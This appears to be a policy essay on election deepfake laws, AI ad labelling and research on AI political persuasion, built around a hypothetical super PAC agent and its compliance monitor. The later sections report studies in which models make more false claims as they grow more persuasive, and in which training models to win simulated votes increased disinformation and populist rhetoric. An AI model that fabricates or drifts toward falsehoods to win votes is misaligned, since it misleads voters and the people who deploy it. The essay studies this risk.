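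Minnesota's deception ban expressly covers false information about threats to physical safety. Another part of the law bans actual threats. Someone suing under that part only has to show that a reasonable person would feel intimidated, not that the sender meant to intimidate. A model could estimate how a reasonable person would react, but the check above sends all such messages to a human reviewer because election reminders rarely need to mention the police.

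The choice of recipients can also make a true message harmful. In 2006, thousands of Latino voters received letters in Spanish warning that immigrants who voted could go to prison. This was false, because naturalised citizens may vote. A more careful author could accurately write "It is a crime for noncitizens to vote in federal elections" and send it only to citizens with Spanish surnames.

A monitor that checked one text at a time would allow this message everywhere. It would have to compare the recipient list with the rest of the voter file to detect who was left out. But uneven targeting is normal, since campaigns send most of their voting reminders to likely supporters. The monitor could reasonably allow an uneven list when the message is a reminder of polling hours and refer it for review when the message warns about prison.

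## Deepfake bans and disclosure labels

Deepfake laws usually cover only invented words and actions, so a monitor needs to know what a candidate actually said and did. A monitor can check a polling place against an official list, but no office publishes a list of everything a candidate has said. During the 2026 Senate race in Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender. Talarico replied, "They are lying about a candidate in this race" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

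MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with deepfake laws as of July 2026, though courts have blocked some of them. Most of these laws allow a deepfake if it carries a label. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as the states that ban deceptive deepfakes even when they are labeled. Oregon probably doesn't belong on that list, since OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, describes Oregon's law as a disclosure requirement. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) describes another kind of law, which gives people rights over their own face and voice. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate could sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over a copied trademark.

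### The parts of a deepfake law

The table uses three states to show how much these laws differ. It draws on the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024).

| Part | Texas | Minnesota | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Video | Video, audio, images | Video, audio, images |
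| How somebody made it | Any method | Mostly by technical means, not by a human impersonator | Generative AI that created it or changed its meaning |
| Realism | Appears to show a real person's action | A reasonable person would believe it | Falsely appears authentic or truthful |
| Mental element | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the election | Knows or recklessly disregards that it is a deepfake, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the election | Knows or recklessly disregards that the candidate didn't say or do it |
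| Period | 30 days before an election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election |
| Does a label make it legal? | The text doesn't mention labels | The text doesn't mention labels | Yes |
| Satire | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt |
| Lowest penalty tier | Misdemeanor | Up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both | At least $100, or 10 percent of the money spent promoting it |

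Minnesota's ban also applies only if the person shown did not consent. A candidate for state or local office who violates it forfeits the nomination or office, a far heavier penalty than the fine.

The method of production is the easiest part for a monitor to check when the agent it monitors made the video, because the log contains the call to the video generator. Colorado's law complicates this check by exempting minor edits that don't change the meaning a reasonable person would take from the content. Brightening a dark shot of a rally is clearly minor, but filling its empty seats with AI-generated supporters probably isn't. Even then, the ban would apply only if the ad also made a candidate appear to say or do something false.

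Whether a ban applies can also depend on who is shown. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026), by researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, describes an ad in which a fake Dr. Anthony Fauci runs around a state fair with a huge syringe. Minnesota's definition covers any individual, but in Colorado the sender must know or disregard that "the depicted candidate" didn't do what the ad shows. A fake Fauci therefore seems to fall outside Colorado's ban, since he is neither a candidate nor an officeholder.

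Deepfakes are also hard to classify when they show a candidate speaking words he wrote but never said aloud. IBTimes UK describes a National Republican Senatorial Committee video in which an AI-generated Talarico reads his own old tweets and adds comments he never made. The added comments are plainly false, but if the video had contained only the tweets, lawyers could dispute whether Talarico had "said" them, since he wrote every word but never read them on camera. A monitor can check the script against the tweets but can't settle that dispute.

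Time windows are simple to program but easy to avoid. On January 21, 2026, Republican Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted a fake video of a primary rival as a "show dog" without disclosing that AI had made it, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The primary was 41 days away, so the post fell outside the 30-day window of Texas's ban. In June, more than four months before the general election, PolitiFact found that AI ads from the group Citizens for Sanity had been shown about 1.4 million times on Facebook. A communication researcher told PolitiFact that much of the damage will already have happened by the time the Texas ban starts.

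A monitor also has to check an ad throughout its run. The Colorado Secretary of State says the state's rule covers a deepfake that began circulating before the window opened and continues inside it. Minnesota also makes it a crime to enter into an agreement to disseminate a deepfake. An agent that buys the advertising slot has made such an agreement before the ad runs, so the monitor should check the ad before the purchase.

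Some state laws don't cover federal races. According to The Dallas Express, the Texas ban applies only to state-level contests, which would exclude Paxton's ad. Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* reports a similar gap in Wisconsin, where congressional candidate Rebecca Cooke objected to an AI video that showed her planning to profit from corruption. Her lawyers could only accuse her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, of "violating the spirit of the law". He kept making AI videos but began to represent her as a cartoon duck with a very similar voice. The Minnesota and Colorado laws include federal candidates in their definitions.

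### Labels and judgements

An agent can meet a labeling duty when it makes the media. It doesn't need to predict how viewers will react, and it already has most of the information the label requires.

Colorado's label is close to a specification. It is a fixed sentence telling viewers that the video "has been edited" and that what it shows "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". On screen, the sentence must be at least as large as any other text. In audio, a voice must read it at the start and the end, at the same pitch, speed and volume as most of the recording. Recordings longer than two minutes must also repeat it at least every minute. The file's metadata must contain the sentence, the name of the tool used, and the date and time of creation.

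Software can check nearly all of this. The exceptions are the requirements that the label on a video with no other text be "easily readable by the average viewer" and that the label be permanent as far as technically feasible. Social networks often strip metadata from uploaded files, so the monitor can confirm what the agent sent but not what voters receive.

It is much harder to decide whether the video would deceive a reasonable person or counts as satire. NHPR describes an ad that few people would believe, in which Abdul El-Sayed and three other left-wing politicians, dressed as ancient Greeks, plot inside a Trojan horse. But an ad from North Carolina state senator Michael Lee's campaign seems to have fooled some viewers, even though it showed his opponent, yoga studio owner Jessica Bichler, bending into impossible poses and carried a disclaimer about "silly video clips". Jones Walker's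 *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) reports that Bichler's supporters asked her how Lee had got into her studio and why she had agreed to let him film her.

Those supporters might not meet a statute's "reasonable person" standard, but their questions suggest that a language model judging the ad by how impossible it looks could overestimate how many people would notice that it is fake.

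A super PAC can avoid many of these judgements by having its agent label every synthetic depiction of a real person, including jokes. In a state like Colorado, the monitor then never has to decide whether an ad is satire. It only has to apply the right label. The wording differs between states, but an agent can easily produce a version for each. This policy doesn't work in states where a label is no defence.

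### One video under two laws

Suppose the super PAC Lakeshore Votes opposes Nora Whitlock, a candidate for governor who once voted for a budget that cut money for rural clinics. The agent generates a realistic clip of her telling a donor, "Nobody out there will miss a few clinics." She never said this. The agent proposes to spend $80,000 showing the clip online from October 1, 2026, until the election on November 3.

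If Whitlock is running in Colorado, the clip meets every part of the ban. Generative AI made it, it looks authentic, the audience includes voters, and October 1 is within 90 days of the election. The log contains the agent's own draft of the line, so Lakeshore Votes would struggle to argue that it had no reason to doubt the quote. Nothing in the clip marks it as a joke. The penalty for running it without a label would be at least $8,000, or 10 percent of the $80,000.

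The monitor therefore blocks the clip and returns the disclosure sentence Colorado requires. The agent adds it in letters as large as the headline, fills in the metadata and tries again, and the monitor allows the ad under this law. Whitlock could still sue for defamation, because Colorado's law doesn't rule out other claims.

If she is running in Minnesota instead, the unlabelled clip is almost certainly illegal. It is realistic, she hasn't consented to it, a super PAC can hardly deny that it wants to influence the election, and absentee voting began on September 18. The clip might be illegal even with a label. Lakeshore Votes could argue that no reasonable person would believe a video labelled as false in large letters. A prosecutor could reply that the law concerns how realistic the depiction is, and that legislators would have written a label defence if they had wanted one. The monitor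 should refer the labelled version to a lawyer, or the agent could propose something else.

| Version of the ad | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic clip, no label | Illegal | Almost certainly illegal |
| Realistic clip, Colorado's label | Legal under this law | Unclear |
| Obvious cartoon of Whitlock | Legal | Legal |
| Lookalike actor speaking the same line | Legal under this law | Legal under this law |

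The last row shows that whether these laws apply depends heavily on how the impersonation is made. A good lookalike could deceive as many voters as the generated clip, but both states leave human impersonation to other laws.

In Texas, the opening date would matter more. The ad would start legally on October 1, 33 days before the election, and enter the banned period on October 4. Prosecutors would also have to prove an intent to deceive. A label would be good evidence against such intent, even though the statute doesn't mention labels.

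### California and Hawaii

Two federal trial courts have struck down deepfake laws in cases brought by satirists. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody campaign ad for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and signed two bills that September. AB 2839 restricted deceptive media in election communications. AB 2655 required large platforms to take down deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election.

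Kohls sued within minutes of the signing. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his own lawyers, legislators had replaced AB 2839's exemption for satire with a labelling requirement. Kohls argued that the required label would be too large to fit on his videos, and that the law's terms were too vague for a satirist to know what was legal. California answered that it was protecting elections and that AB 2839 didn't censor anyone, since a speaker could simply add the disclaimer.

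The court blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down on August 29, 2025. It held that the required label would "kill the joke", and that California had resorted to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and replies. The law also let people who had suffered no injury sue. On vagueness, the court pointed out that the state couldn't say whether Kohls's own video, the best-known example of what the law addresses, was illegal. The law therefore gives programmers very little guidance.

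A judge had struck down AB 2655 earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The ruling was based on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. The challengers' brief of March 2026 defends the ruling on AB 2655, and MultiState still listed both laws as blocked in July.

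Hawaii's Act 191 applied from February of each election year until the general election. It banned advertisements containing "materially deceptive media" if the sender recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people voted. An ad was legal if it carried a label, but in a video the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any other text, and edited media had to cite their original sources. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the law.

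The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* quotes the ruling at length. Hawaii's expert argued that deepfakes are realistic, memorable and spread too quickly for replies to counter them. The Babylon Bee's expert answered that the same is true of written misinformation, and that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce its spread. Judge Shanlyn Park thought that targeted replies and teaching people to spot fakes could serve the state's purpose while restricting speech less. Hawaii had objected that education would cost more, but a state may not restrict speech to save money.

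Park also noted that the state conceded that much of what it banned was already defamation, and offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate. The act was also vague because it referred to a "risk" of harm. Speakers would have to estimate that risk, and officials could estimate it differently depending on which side an ad supported.

The argument about vagueness is persuasive. A monitor would face the same difficulty as the speaker, since any effective attack ad risks harming its target's chances. The argument about replies is weaker, because a fake released the night before an election leaves no time to reply, and education works too slowly to help. But Hawaii's ban covered more than the last few days before an election, so this objection would support a ban on a much shorter period than the one Park struck down. Research summarised by Jones Walker also counts against the claim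 that deepfakes resemble other misinformation, because people found a fabricated story more credible as video than as text or audio.

### Minnesota's law survives for now

Minnesota's ban remains in force mainly because its challengers ran into procedural obstacles. The social media company X Corp. sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, arguing that the law violated free speech rights and conflicted with Section 230. According to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025), the judge let X proceed only with its Section 230 claim and postponed the constitutional claims because Kohls had already challenged the same law in a case then on appeal.

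Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's motion on that claim in December 2025 because X lacked standing, which requires a person who sues to face a real injury. Minnesota punishes only those who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, X had described itself as "agnostic" about why its users post, and its lawyer admitted that X didn't spread deepfakes with that intent. FindLaw notes that the users could still face charges.

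The state legislator Mary Franson, who sued alongside Kohls, asked for an order blocking enforcement during the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused in February 2026 because she had waited 16 months after the law passed. The trial judge had decided that Kohls lacked standing because his videos carry a parody label, so a reasonable person wouldn't take them for real and the ban didn't cover them. This reasoning gives some support to the view that a label can keep a video outside Minnesota's ban, but a prosecutor might distinguish an absurd parody from a believable clip of a candidate talking about clinics.

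None of these rulings decides whether Minnesota's ban is constitutional. The ban is vulnerable on some of the same grounds as the other laws because it requires no actual harm. But it covers only media that would deceive a reasonable person, and its mental-state requirement is stricter than Hawaii's.

### What a narrower law could cover

Wiley attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to missing exemptions for satire. The lack of an exemption was a large part of the California case, but an exemption alone would not have saved Hawaii's Act 191, because Park's objections to its breadth and vagueness also apply to serious ads.

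The two rulings suggest that a law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only realistic depictions that the sender knows to be false, and excluded parody. It would also require actual harm, such as damage to the reputation of the person shown, and allow only that person to sue. Any required label would be small enough to leave room for the ad. The Babylon Bee proposed restricting lawsuits to candidates harmed by unprotected false speech, which would bring the law close to defamation law. Another model is Hawaii's existing ban on knowingly false reports about a candidate's withdrawal or the time and place of voting.

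Colorado's law has some of these features, including the exemption for satire, but its required label is as large as Hawaii's and it requires no proof of harm. The label requirement could be the law's weakest point in court, although the label's precise dimensions make the requirement easy to program.

Harm occurs only after publication, so a monitor would need a stricter rule of its own, such as referring every realistic clip that shows a real person speaking invented words. For Lakeshore Votes, that rule would cover the Whitlock clip but not a cartoon, a narrator's criticism of her vote, or genuine footage of her speeches.

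Texas's ban on deepfake videos shares a section of the election code with a ban on campaign messages that claim a false source. John Stafford, a Democratic activist, faced charges under the second ban for allegedly sending texts that appeared to come from Republican candidates in a local race. Texas's highest criminal court held that ban unconstitutional, according to the Federalist Society. In a concurrence in *Ex Parte*, Keller (2024) warned that it could make criminals of people who write parodies or use pen names. The deepfake ban is narrower because it requires an intent to deceive, so the ruling doesn't necessarily invalidate it.

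### Federal law on impersonation

No general federal law requires a political ad to disclose its use of AI. The closest federal rule, 52 U.S.C. 30124, long predates deepfakes and bans two kinds of fraudulent misrepresentation.

One ban applies only to federal candidates and their employees or legal agents, who may not fraudulently claim to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The other forbids anyone from fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate or party in order to ask for money.

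The consumer group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission in 2023 to write a regulation applying the statute to deceptive AI ads. In September 2024 the FEC declined and issued an interpretive rule instead. It explained that the statute is "technology neutral", so it covers the same frauds whether somebody commits them with AI, a forged letter or a phone call. The rule didn't add any duty to label AI content.

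This leaves most attack deepfakes outside the statute. If a candidate's campaign releases a fake recording and passes it off as an official statement from the opponent, that is probably fraudulent misrepresentation. If the campaign puts invented words in the opponent's mouth but ends the ad with its own "paid for by" line, it has lied about the opponent but hasn't clearly misrepresented who is speaking. Public Citizen argued more broadly that a convincing deepfake in effect speaks for the person it imitates. Lakeshore Votes, as an independent super PAC, isn't a candidate or a candidate's employee or legal agent, so the ban on damaging impersonation wouldn't normally apply to it in either case.

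The ban on fraudulent fundraising does apply to it. Suppose the agent clones the voice of the candidate it supports and leaves voters a message asking them to "chip in to my campaign", with a link to the super PAC's donation page. A monitor can catch this by checking whether the account receiving the money belongs to the campaign of the person who appears to be asking. If it doesn't, the monitor should block the message, because the request is deceptive even if the script was approved and the donation page is real.

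### Simpler rules in South Korea, Brazil and the EU

Other countries have adopted rules that leave a monitor with less to decide. South Korea amended its Public Official Election Act in December 2023. In the 90 days before an election, nobody may campaign with AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, even if the material is labeled. Before that period, campaigns may use such material if they label it. Violating the 90-day ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of between 10 and 50 million won.

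The South Korean ban doesn't depend on whether the content is false or harmful, or on whether the person shown agreed to it, so it also covers a candidate who uses a realistic AI double to read a truthful speech. The monitor would need to know the date and the purpose of the content, and to judge whether it looks realistic. It could avoid that judgement by blocking all synthetic people in campaign material for 90 days, but this would also block some obvious cartoons.

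Brazil's Superior Electoral Court went further in February 2024, when it banned synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy. The ban covers living, dead and fictional people, and it applies even if the person gave permission. For a violation, a candidate can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. Other AI-generated campaign material needs a label. Under these rules, the Whitlock clip would be illegal even with a label. An AI-generated video of the candidate Lakeshore Votes supports would also be illegal, even if he had approved every word.

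US courts would be very unlikely to accept either ban, given how they treated narrower ones. Both bans would also prohibit harmless uses, such as translating a candidate's speech into another language in the candidate's own voice.

The European Union relies on labels. Since August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, no later than when a person first sees or hears it. The duty isn't limited to political content or election periods, so a monitor doesn't need to check election dates. Companies that supply the AI systems must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect, though legislators gave systems already on the market some extra time.

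The EU requires makers of evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works to disclose AI-generated material, but lets them do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This would meet part of the objection in *Kohls v. Bonta*, where the size of the label was as much the problem as its existence. It also makes an agent's errors less serious, because an ad misclassified as satire would still carry some disclosure. Applying the definition of a deepfake still requires judgement, however, because it covers only content that would falsely appear authentic to a person.

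### Labels in the 2026 midterms

Most midterm ads that used AI did not disclose it. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found 164 ads by early September that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI. Of these, 69 percent had no AI disclaimer, and they accounted for 78 percent of the spending. By October 11, the project had found 220 such ads, at a cost of $137 million, and the share without a disclaimer had risen to 73 percent.

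The true share of unlabelled ads is probably higher, because one of the project's methods is to search for ads with AI disclaimers, so it finds labelled ads more easily. But an unlabelled ad isn't necessarily illegal. The count includes ads in states without a deepfake law and ads that use AI-generated handshakes instead of stock footage.

A better test of the laws is to compare states that have them with states that don't. Travis Ridout, the project's co-director, did so for the September data, according to Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. In states with disclosure laws, 29 percent of the AI ads carried a disclaimer, compared with 32 percent in states without such laws. This suggests that the laws hadn't yet made labels much more common. It doesn't show that they discouraged labels, because with only 164 ads, the three-point gap represents just a few ads.

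Ridout cautioned that some of the ads may have aired before a law took effect and that others fell outside their states' laws. Tennessee's law, for example, covers only deepfakes that impersonate candidates. A fair measure of compliance would count only ads that a law required to carry a label, which would mean applying each state's definitions to every ad.

Enforcement has often come late. New York's Democratic Party complained to the state elections board in August about an ad in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park. The ad named the campaign of Hochul's opponent, Bruce Blakeman, as its sponsor but didn't mention AI. Oregon's secretary of state was still investigating Jonathan Lockwood's unlabelled videos in July, after he had lost a Republican congressional primary. Mississippi's attorney general acted before the vote,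 asking a Democratic Senate campaign on October 23 to take down its AI ads about Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith.

Campaigns also have a reason to leave labels off. In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and others at New York University showed people ads for invented candidates with Michigan's label, Florida's label or none. Brennen says in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* that viewers thought less of candidates whose ads carried a label, mainly when the candidate belonged to their own party or to none. The effects were small, partly because many people missed the labels. Boston 25 News reports that up to 37 percent didn't remember seeing one, and that a label on an attack ad hurt the ad's maker more than its target.

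An agent that adds every required label automatically would therefore put its principal at a slight disadvantage against rivals who ignore the law. Colorado's penalty of at least 10 percent of the money spent promoting a post could outweigh that disadvantage if the state enforced it reliably, but its $100 minimum for posts with no paid promotion probably wouldn't.

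## Lawful persuasion by AI and the limits AI companies set

An agent can obey all four bodies of law and still try hard to change votes. Suppose the super PAC Lakeshore Votes has its agent text a retired nurse in a rural county. The agent tells her, accurately, that Nora Whitlock voted for a budget that cut money for rural clinics. The nurse replies that Whitlock seems decent. Within seconds, the agent answers with the size of the cut, the date her nearest clinic closed and the opponent's plan to reopen it. It has similar conversations with 10,000 other people and tailors each one to the person's replies.

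No campaign asked for these texts, the money behind them is American, and they contain no deepfakes or false voting information. A US legislature would struggle to ban them, because the First Amendment protects persuasion about candidates. Any limits therefore have to come mainly from the super PAC or the company that supplies its model.

### How much a conversation changes

Lin and colleagues tested this kind of conversation before the 2024 presidential election and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes. According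 to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, that is roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

The effects were larger elsewhere. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to 10 points, according to AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The largest shift came among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Voters may have had weaker opinions about that measure than about Trump.

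*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Science*, examined what makes a model persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be persuasive. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

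Tailoring mattered less than many people feared, as giving the models information about the listener added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The question is not fully settled, because *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that ads matched to the reader's personality were more persuasive. Still, the agent's ability to answer the nurse's objection probably helps Lakeshore Votes more than a detailed profile of her would.

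Newer models have also outperformed professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

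The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. A super PAC that wanted its agent to be no more persuasive than a skilled volunteer could have the monitor limit the length and speed of the agent's replies, which is easy to program.

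### Persuasion and accuracy

The conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81 percent were accurate. But when they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

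David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* studies, told Scientific American that a model runs out of accurate evidence and starts "making up claims". Consistent with this, when the researchers in the *Science* study told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason they persuade people. If so, Lakeshore Votes could insist on accuracy without losing much persuasive power, though strict fact-checking would leave the agent with fewer claims.

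In all three countries in the *Nature* study, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Rand suggested to AFP that the models were reproducing a pattern in their training data. Two super PACs backing candidates on opposite sides could therefore give the same model the same instructions and get different error rates.

Listeners are unlikely to catch the errors. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences.

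### From paid participants to voters

These experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign has to get strangers to answer a text, and most don't. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would produce 500 to 2,000 long conversations. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about one participant in 25 changed their stated vote. If the same proportion did so here, those conversations would change 20 to 80 stated votes.

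Even that estimate may be too high. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, fewer than 1 percent of recipients answered the assistant from the group Defend Our Courts, which would lower the estimate to between four and seven. People who reply to a campaign text also differ from survey participants, and people don't always vote as they say they will.

The effects also fade. About a third of the shift in the American experiment remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This gives campaigns a reason to hold such conversations close to the election, when there is least time to correct an error.

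Cost comparisons are more favourable to AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 by traditional methods. Its simulations suggest that chatbots are a useful campaign tool rather than a threat to elections, as long as reaching people remains difficult. The models have improved since. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that conversations with four models raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video ad. The video lasted at most a minute, though, so some of the difference may be because people spent longer on the subject when talking to a model.

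Getting people to act may be a different skill from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and of the eight strategies tested, arguing with facts was the least effective at getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

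An agent told to raise turnout among likely supporters might therefore do better by helping them plan when to vote than by arguing about clinics, and planning messages contain fewer claims to check. But signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, so these results can't show how many more people would vote.

### Training a model to win votes

Campaigns may also train a model on voters' reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and real biographies of congressional candidates. The training went as follows:

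1. The model reads a biography and writes two campaign statements, each after some private notes.
2. Twenty simulated voters read both statements. Each is GPT-4o mini playing a person with a different biography.
3. Each simulated voter writes down its thoughts and picks a statement.
4. The researchers keep the statement that most voters picked, along with the notes behind it, and discard the other.
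5. They train the model to produce text like the winner.

In the last step, let *a* be the candidate's biography, *m* the winning statement with its notes, and π(*m* | *a*) the probability that the model writes *m* after reading *a*. Training minimises

−log π(*m* | *a*)

which makes the winning text more probable. A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each simulated voter thought of the two statements. Nothing in either method rewards lying, and the instructions told the models to stay truthful.

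El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 other candidates. The Llama model trained with text feedback beat its untrained version in 54.9 percent of contests. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found disinformation in 6.4 percent of the trained Llama model's statements, up from 5.1 percent before training. The Qwen model's rate rose from 5.7 to 7.2 percent. Populist language, such as attacks on "the radical progressive left", also became more common in both models' statements.

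The paper's summary reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation. The two figures come from different models, and the second is a relative increase, equal to about 1.3 percentage points. That is smaller than it sounds, but it still matters when a super PAC sends a million texts.

The simulated voters are a bigger weakness. When El and Zou described them by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, the trained models still won more votes and became more populist, but the average change in disinformation was zero, and one version produced 12 percent less. Simulated voters also can't look up a claim or hear the other side's reply, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish fabrications. Their only test on humans used product descriptions, and people preferred the trained model's version 56 percent of the time. That result supports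 using the simulation to predict what sells, but it doesn't show how voters respond to false political claims.

The experiment is still a useful warning for a super PAC, because the PAC's agent can make the same selection without any training. If the agent tries several messages each day and keeps whichever gets the most replies, it will keep an invented detail that attracts replies. The monitor should therefore check the facts in each message before the agent tests it, and record how often it blocks drafts. If that rate climbs from week to week, the agent may be drifting toward false claims that attract replies.

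### Falsehood as the dividing line

Many people would accept the nurse's conversation as persuasion but object to manipulation, though it is often unclear what counts as manipulation. One proposal is to draw the line at false statements of fact.

A monitor can do much of this work. Campaign texting vendors already restrict their agents to approved material, so the monitor can check whether that material supports each claim. Peters and colleagues' test of how chatbots describe party positions shows how such a check could work. Three small models answer yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it adds unsupported claims or presents a party's opinion as fact, and the majority answer is used. Other questions in the test, such as whether the response praises a position, would be useless here because praising positions is the agent's job.

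The approved material can support a claim that is false. If a candidate's speech contains a false statistic, an agent can repeat it faithfully to thousands of people. The super PAC therefore needs a separate file of evidence for contested claims, and someone to keep it up to date.

A list of true facts can also mislead. Suppose Whitlock voted for the clinic cuts only after the governor threatened to veto a larger budget. A text that leaves out the threat is accurate, but her supporters would call it unfair. The monitor could flag the omission if its records included the veto threat, but a rule requiring every attack to include the target's best defence would ban most campaign advertising.

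### Hidden identity or purpose

Another proposal is to ask whether the listener knows who is speaking and why. Most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, according to CBS News. Since 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot to influence a vote by misleading people about whether it is human, but the law covers only large online platforms, so it probably doesn't apply to ordinary text messages. The European Union's AI Act has required suppliers since August 2026 to design conversational systems to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

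The sender's identity is the easiest of these facts for a monitor to observe. The monitor can check that the first text names Lakeshore Votes and states that an AI is writing. It can also block a message signed by "Megan, a volunteer from Eau Claire" if the super PAC's records contain no such person. Networks of invented people are harder to detect because each account may look ordinary on its own.

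Disclosure wouldn't make the agent much less persuasive. Lin and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would talk to an AI, and the conversations still changed their preferences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that research so far hasn't found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. A disclosure rule therefore protects a voter's right to know without greatly reducing the campaign's ability to persuade, which makes the rule easier for a super PAC to accept.

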